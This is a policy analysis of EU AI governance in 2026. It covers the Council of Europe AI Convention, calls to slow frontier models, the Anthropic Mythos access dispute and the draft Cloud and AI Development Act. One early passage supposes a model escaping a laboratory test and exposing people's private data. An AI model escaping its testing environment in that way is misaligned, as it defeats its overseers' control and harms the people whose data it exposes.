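The treaty changes little inside the EU for now. The Commission argued that the Union should join alone because the Convention and the AI Act largely overlap, and that overlap also means the Convention adds few new duties. It could matter more later, because international agreements that the EU has concluded rank above ordinary EU legislation. Judges must interpret the AI Act in line with the Convention where they can, and legislators who amend the Act would have to keep enough of it to satisfy the Convention, though the Convention's general wording makes this requirement easy to meet.

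On research, the treaty may require more than the Act does. The European Commission treats the two research exemptions as equivalent, but the treaty covers any testing that could interfere with human rights, while the Act covers research testing only in real-world conditions. If a model escaped from a laboratory test and exposed people's private data, the treaty could well apply where the Act, read narrowly, would not.

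The EU also ratified at an awkward time, eight days after the Omnibus deal. It promised to protect human rights mainly through a law whose strictest human rights safeguards would not apply until December 2027. If the Convention took effect before then, the EU would have to rely on its older data protection and anti-discrimination laws.

### One ratification out of five

The Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe, and enters into force a little over three months after the fifth. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. Some web pages wrongly report that the treaty took effect in 2025. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) gave the date as 1 November 2025 and listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway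 among the countries that had ratified. None of the three has ratified, and France has not signed.

The EU's decision to join without its member countries makes the threshold harder to reach. Its ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from members of the Council of Europe, because the EU is not a member. Its 27 countries are members, but under the EU Council's decision they stay out. The three ratifications must therefore come from the other 19 members, of which 15 have signed. Norway is an obvious candidate because it is adopting the AI Act. The United States signed under President Joe Biden, but ratification under Donald Trump looks unlikely.

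### The push for a global agreement in autumn 2026

The Convention does little to address the risk that alarmed governments after the AI incidents of summer 2026. It does not cover defence or most research, and it does not limit how capable developers may make their models. That autumn the Commission looked for agreement elsewhere.

On 16 September, von der Leyen called for efforts to "pace the frontier", or slow the development of the most advanced models, in her annual State of the Union speech. According to the European Commission's summary of the speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the EU will bring the main laboratories together to discuss how it can support this, and will work with like-minded partners on evaluating models, verification and early warning. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* that von der Leyen gave no date for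 the meeting and did not name the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had coined the phrase in an essay four days earlier. He wanted rival laboratories to slow down together, let outside evaluators work inside them and seek an exemption from American antitrust law so that they could coordinate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that competition already gives companies a reason to build safely.

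Von der Leyen argued that if the people developing the technology want to slow down, Europe should want it too. It is odd for a regulator to rely on the judgement of the companies it supervises. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, quote Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute, who disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Commission had helped industry loosen the EU's digital rules. Risto Uuk, who writes the AI Act newsletter, welcomed her directness about the risks but thought clear red lines were missing. He also wanted to know what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control.

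American officials and some technology executives argue that slowing down could give China an advantage. They can also fairly ask what Europe would give up, since few of the laboratories that would slow down are European. Von der Leyen said that Europe does not need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. In her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) also told Parliament that "only Europe can provide true sovereignty to Europeans", yet her plan for frontier models depends on the cooperation of American companies. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface warned that Europe still needs enough technical expertise of its own, and that the ability to evaluate models is one of the skills developed at the frontier.

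Five days after the speech, von der Leyen signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) with leaders or ministers of twenty countries, including Finland and Norway, which led the call. The signatories ask for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They are more cautious about a new international body, asking only that UN members "explore creating" one that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did France, the home of Mistral. By late October Finland and Norway had promised expert talks but set no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Canada has separately proposed a Technology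 Stability Board for AI, which the civil society letter of November asked EU leaders to support.

Eight EU countries, including Germany and Spain, signed the Finnish and Norwegian call in their own names alongside von der Leyen. So although the Commission alone spoke for Europe on the Convention, it may not do so in a future agreement on frontier models. The Council's April decision left this open, because governments said they would reassess the division of powers for each new AI agreement.

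In November the Commission saw a new chance for a global pact on AI when the Democrats won both houses of the US Congress, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. Brussels had so far failed to win Trump over and hoped his weaker position would make a pact more likely, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. But the president conducts negotiations with other countries, and even a domestic AI law needs his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, so until January 2029 a binding agreement that includes the United States will depend largely on Trump.

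## The plan to depend less on foreign technology

Von der Leyen's view that Europe can profit from frontier AI without developing it is right only as long as foreign companies keep selling it to Europeans. Europe imports over 80% of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mostly from the United States, according to Blancato's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026), a brief for Harvard's Belfer Center. In cloud computing, where customers rent storage and processing power over the internet, three foreign companies hold more than 70% of the European market. EU suppliers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not grown since, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the draft law meant to reverse the trend.

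Europe makes 8 to 10% of the world's chips, about the same share as in the 1990s. Its position in AI chips is weaker than that share suggests, because the American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that train large models and has them made in Taiwan. Makers of the most advanced chips do depend on Europe for one thing, the machines they need from the Dutch company ASML. The EU is also short of data centres. It has about 12 gigawatts of capacity, and the Commission writes that the shortage pushes European companies to use foreign-owned infrastructure.

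### Two interruptions in 2026

In early April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic let only selected organisations use it, to repair their own systems, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Europeans complained that they had no access, and the EU's institutions had none for about two months. CPO Magazine reports that some American and British organisations had the model. According to The Next Web, euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank also wanted it because Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use daily.

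From April onwards the EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model without success, and Anthropic cited the risk of misuse, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco in late May to request it in person, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic announced 150 more participants in some 15 countries, including ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to settle the terms. The EU had to wait, as did most of the world, because a company decided to restrict access for a stated safety reason.

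The US government caused the second interruption. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company believed the order was a misunderstanding. By November Anthropic had released a successor, Fable 5.2.

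The June order showed that one letter from an American department can end Europeans' access to a product the same evening. European customers had no way to appeal. The order was not blackmail, because the American government asked Europe for nothing in return.

### Four levels of cloud sovereignty

Nine days before that order, the Commission had presented its Technological Sovereignty Package. It contains two draft laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) and Chips Act 2.0, and two strategy papers, on open-source software and on digital technology in the energy system. CADA would affect foreign suppliers most directly, because it would sort cloud services into four levels and specify which level public bodies should buy.

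The European Commission sets out the criteria in an annex. The table's shares for levels 1, 2 and 4 are the Commission's working assumptions, which the law firm William Fry reports on Mondaq. The share for level 3 is the remainder.

| Level | Main demands on the supplier | Who may control the supplier | Share of public-sector work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An EU company, with equipment and customer data in the EU | Anyone, unless their country's law makes suppliers report unexploited software flaws to the state | about 70% |
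| 2 | Also staff in the EU, an outside audit, a cybersecurity certificate and a full list of software components | Anyone, if the supplier shows that a foreign state cannot reach the data, disrupt the service or impose its sanctions | about 20% |
| 3 | Also staff who are EU citizens | EU owners, or owners from a country the Commission has recognised | about 9% |
| 4 | Also a top-grade certificate and no foreign control over how the software develops | EU owners only | about 1% |

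The level 1 condition about software flaws would probably shut Chinese-controlled suppliers out of public contracts altogether, because China has required companies to report newly found flaws to the government since 2021.

Every public body that rents cloud services would have to buy at least level 1, with narrow exceptions. For the higher levels, governments would first assess which public activities contribute to "the preservation of public order". The fields concerned include energy, health care, transport, water, policing, border management and defence, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington. Each government would make its own assessment, so two countries could put the same kind of hospital record at different levels. Private operators of essential services may make similar assessments, and the Commission could later require some of them to do so.

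The main obstacle for American suppliers is the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that allows American authorities to compel a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. Level 1 allows this, but level 2 requires the supplier to prevent it. William Fry expects that an American company might have to isolate much of its European business to do so, while Blancato thinks the "sovereign clouds" that American companies have set up with majority European partners could meet the requirement. Level 3 rules out suppliers with an American parent company, whatever their technical safeguards. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, has conceded that US companies would find the top levels very difficult to reach while the CLOUD Act remains in force.

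A supplier from outside the EU can reach level 3 if the Commission formally recognises its home country. That country must protect personal data well enough to hold an "adequacy decision" under the GDPR, have no power to make cloud companies degrade or cut off a service, and keep its own cloud market open to European providers. The supplier must also show, as at level 2, that its home government cannot reach the data or interrupt the service. The Commission discussed its plans with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom while preparing the law. The United States would struggle to meet the second condition after the June order, although that order concerned AI models and not cloud services.

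### One ministry, four contracts

An interior ministry might want to rent cloud services from the Irish subsidiary of an American company, with data centres in Dublin and Frankfurt. The ministry's staff-training portal needs only level 1. The subsidiary is an EU company, keeps the data in the Union, and can bid on the basis of a self-assessment. An American court could still order the parent company to hand over the portal's data.

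If the government's assessment puts passport applications at level 2, the subsidiary has to replace support engineers in Seattle with staff in the EU, pass an outside audit and show that its parent cannot access the applications. It could let the ministry hold the only encryption keys, but software usually has to decrypt an application to process it. The subsidiary could also give a European partner control of the operation.

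The American company's subsidiary cannot bid for the border-control database, which is at level 3, but the parent can license the software to a European-controlled operator, much as Google works with S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales. The subsidiary cannot bid for a small store of intelligence files at level 4 either, and a licence does not help there because the American company still decides how the software develops.

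The ministry would also have to award points for "Union added value", such as research or components from the EU. The preamble suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120. If a European bidder earned 12 of those 15 points and the American one earned 3, the European bidder would win only if it trailed by less than nine points on everything else.

None of this would have kept Fable 5 running in June. At levels 2 and 3, a supplier must have a plan for replacing foreign software if a foreign state restricts it, but the plan helps little unless a comparable model is available elsewhere.

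### Chips and open source

The first Chips Act, proposed in 2022, subsidised factories. In Blancato's judgement, it achieved little because Europe had too few buyers for the factories' chips. Chips Act 2.0 therefore tries to create demand by connecting chipmakers with customers in cloud computing, cars and defence. It would also support a European factory for the most advanced AI chips and speed up permits. Blancato expects only a modest rise in manufacturing and thinks Europe is more likely to become good at designing specialised AI chips.

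The open-source strategy aims to replace some foreign proprietary software with code that anyone can inspect and reuse, starting in public offices. CADA's article on the subject has "open source first" in its title, but it only requires governments to encourage open-source software. Earlier drafts were stricter, according to Blancato.

### Money planned and money hoped for

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Von der Leyen said Europe plans seven AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres, for about €30 billion, and that technological sovereignty as a whole needs at least €500 billion. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reported these figures, and its title indicates that the agreement reached that day concerned Ukraine.

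On 2 December the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, hosted politicians and European technology companies in Paris. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) reports that eight companies, including Mistral, Airbus and BMW, pledged to speed up AI development in Europe. Macron's office, the Élysée, published a joint call for action, *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), and announced EFAI, a public-private initiative for research on "sovereign AI". The companies and the two hosts can start their own projects, but they cannot commit the EU's budget or pass CADA.

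| Sum | Purpose | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| €30 billion | Seven AI gigafactories | Cost of planned projects |
| €2 billion over seven years | Open-source software | Estimate, public and private money |
| €120 billion | Advanced chips | Estimate, public and private money |
| €300 billion by 2036 | Data centres | Estimated investment |
| At least €500 billion | Technological sovereignty as a whole | Von der Leyen's estimate of the need |
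| Up to €150 billion a year | AI projects of the eight companies in Paris | What the projects could generate |

The sums probably overlap, so adding them up would be misleading. The funding for the gigafactories is the closest to a commitment, and it amounts to 6% of the €500 billion that von der Leyen says Europe needs. For CADA itself, the Commission asks for 25 full-time posts, 15 of them filled by existing staff, and expects fees to pay for most of the extra administration. The data centres, which CADA is supposed to triple within five to seven years, depend largely on private investors. However, the Commission estimates that the EU already spends €264 billion a year on American proprietary IT, so €500 billion is less than two years of that spending.

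Blancato doubts that the package will shift the market by itself, remarking that "bureaucracies don't create markets". Electricity also costs more in Europe than in the United States or China. Every country that is building data centres would have to designate at least one zone where permits take no more than twelve months. American companies could build there too, and they are already spending hundreds of billions on data centres in Europe and elsewhere, so the zones could strengthen the companies that Europe wants to depend on less.

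### Too weak or too closed

Parliament's researchers still listed CADA as legislation in progress on 18 November. A week earlier, members of Parliament had called for the law to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry compete, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). William Fry thinks the law is unlikely to be adopted before 2027. The rules would apply a year after the law enters into force, so the interior ministry would probably not have to follow them until 2028.

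Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion argue in Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that the draft is too weak to open the market to new suppliers and will probably preserve the status quo. The 70% of public work at level 1 would escape the detailed risk criteria because it does not count as preserving public order. A city that wanted stricter conditions for its school records might then be unable to demand more than level 1 requires. Level 2 could still admit American "sovereign clouds", and the Commission could open level 3 to more countries after the law has passed, perhaps under foreign pressure.

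Warso and Irion also object that the levels cover software but not hardware, so a level 4 cloud could run entirely on American chips. They are right that this leaves a large dependence in place. But if the levels did cover AI chips, hardly any supplier could reach the top levels, because Europe has no substitute for Nvidia's chips.

Critics of the draft, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory and fear for their access to the market, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). In *Making the Cloud and AI Development Act work* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American industry group, asks legislators to preserve choice. The German industry association Bitkom takes a middle position in its *Cloud AI Development Act*. It welcomes the four levels but wants them open to trusted partners.

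The member states also disagree. Blancato writes that France favours an explicit preference for European suppliers, that Germany favours a more inclusive approach, and that the Commission left out a "Buy European" requirement to avoid American retaliation. Ireland has reason to be cautious because the large American technology companies run their European business from there and pay a substantial share of its corporation tax.

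### Whether the two aims conflict

Von der Leyen presented the package as a matter of "making our own choices". If she is right that dependence takes choices away, that dependence also threatens the AI Act, because regulators will hesitate to ban a product that hospitals and ministries cannot replace. Parliament's researchers point out that American companies dominate almost every major layer of software while the US government presses the EU to weaken its digital rules.

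The Commission's dealings with Anthropic partly test whether it can enforce its rules against a company whose technology it needs. In May its officials were asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, and by October the AI Office was investigating the company, so needing access did not prevent an investigation. The Commission has yet to order a widely used model off the market, which would be a much harder decision.

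Another argument is that Europe will not get an industry of its own until it loosens its rules. Draghi has called both for sovereign cloud services and for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk duties, and the Commission's plan for making Europe an "AI continent" includes regulatory simplification alongside computing power, data and skills. CADA fits this argument badly because a small European cloud company would need the same audits, certificates and software lists for level 2 as Microsoft, with far fewer people to prepare them. Warso and Irion ask in their report's subtitle whether extensive regulation would bring only limited gains in sovereignty.

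Others count the rules themselves as sovereignty. When Trump threatened tariffs over digital laws in August 2025, a Commission spokeswoman replied that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory. The Commission's own research centre includes regulation and global influence in its definition of digital sovereignty. On that view, legislators who drop a rule because a foreign government demands it lose some sovereignty, even if they gain data centres. CADA may be an example, since it omits a "Buy European" duty. But a parliament that accepts a weaker rule to avoid a tariff has also made a choice, perhaps a sensible one. The argument is strongest when legislators would otherwise have kept the rule, but that is hard to establish, as the mixed motives behind the Omnibus show.

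The criticism that CADA is discriminatory also raises a problem for the EU's claim to offer rules that anyone could adopt. The AI Act applies the same requirements to an American hiring tool as to a French one, while CADA's upper levels take the supplier's ownership into account. William Fry observes that a supplier's chances depend less on its engineering than on its corporate structure and home country.

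The Commission replies that the framework is "transparent, non-discriminatory" and open to companies from partner countries that meet the required level. The framework covers what governments buy for themselves, leaves most public work open to American companies and gives European content only a few points. The United States has had its own Buy American Act since 1933. This reply is good for levels 1 and 2 but weaker for the top levels, where an American company cannot qualify however well it protects the data. Still, few governments would let a foreign-controlled company manage their intelligence files.

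The law firm CMS argues that Europe can have both sovereignty and openness if it keeps the restrictions proportionate to the risk, but other governments may be less careful. CADA's four levels would be easier to copy than the AI Act, because a government would only need to replace "the Union" with its own name. European cloud companies would then be foreign-controlled suppliers there.
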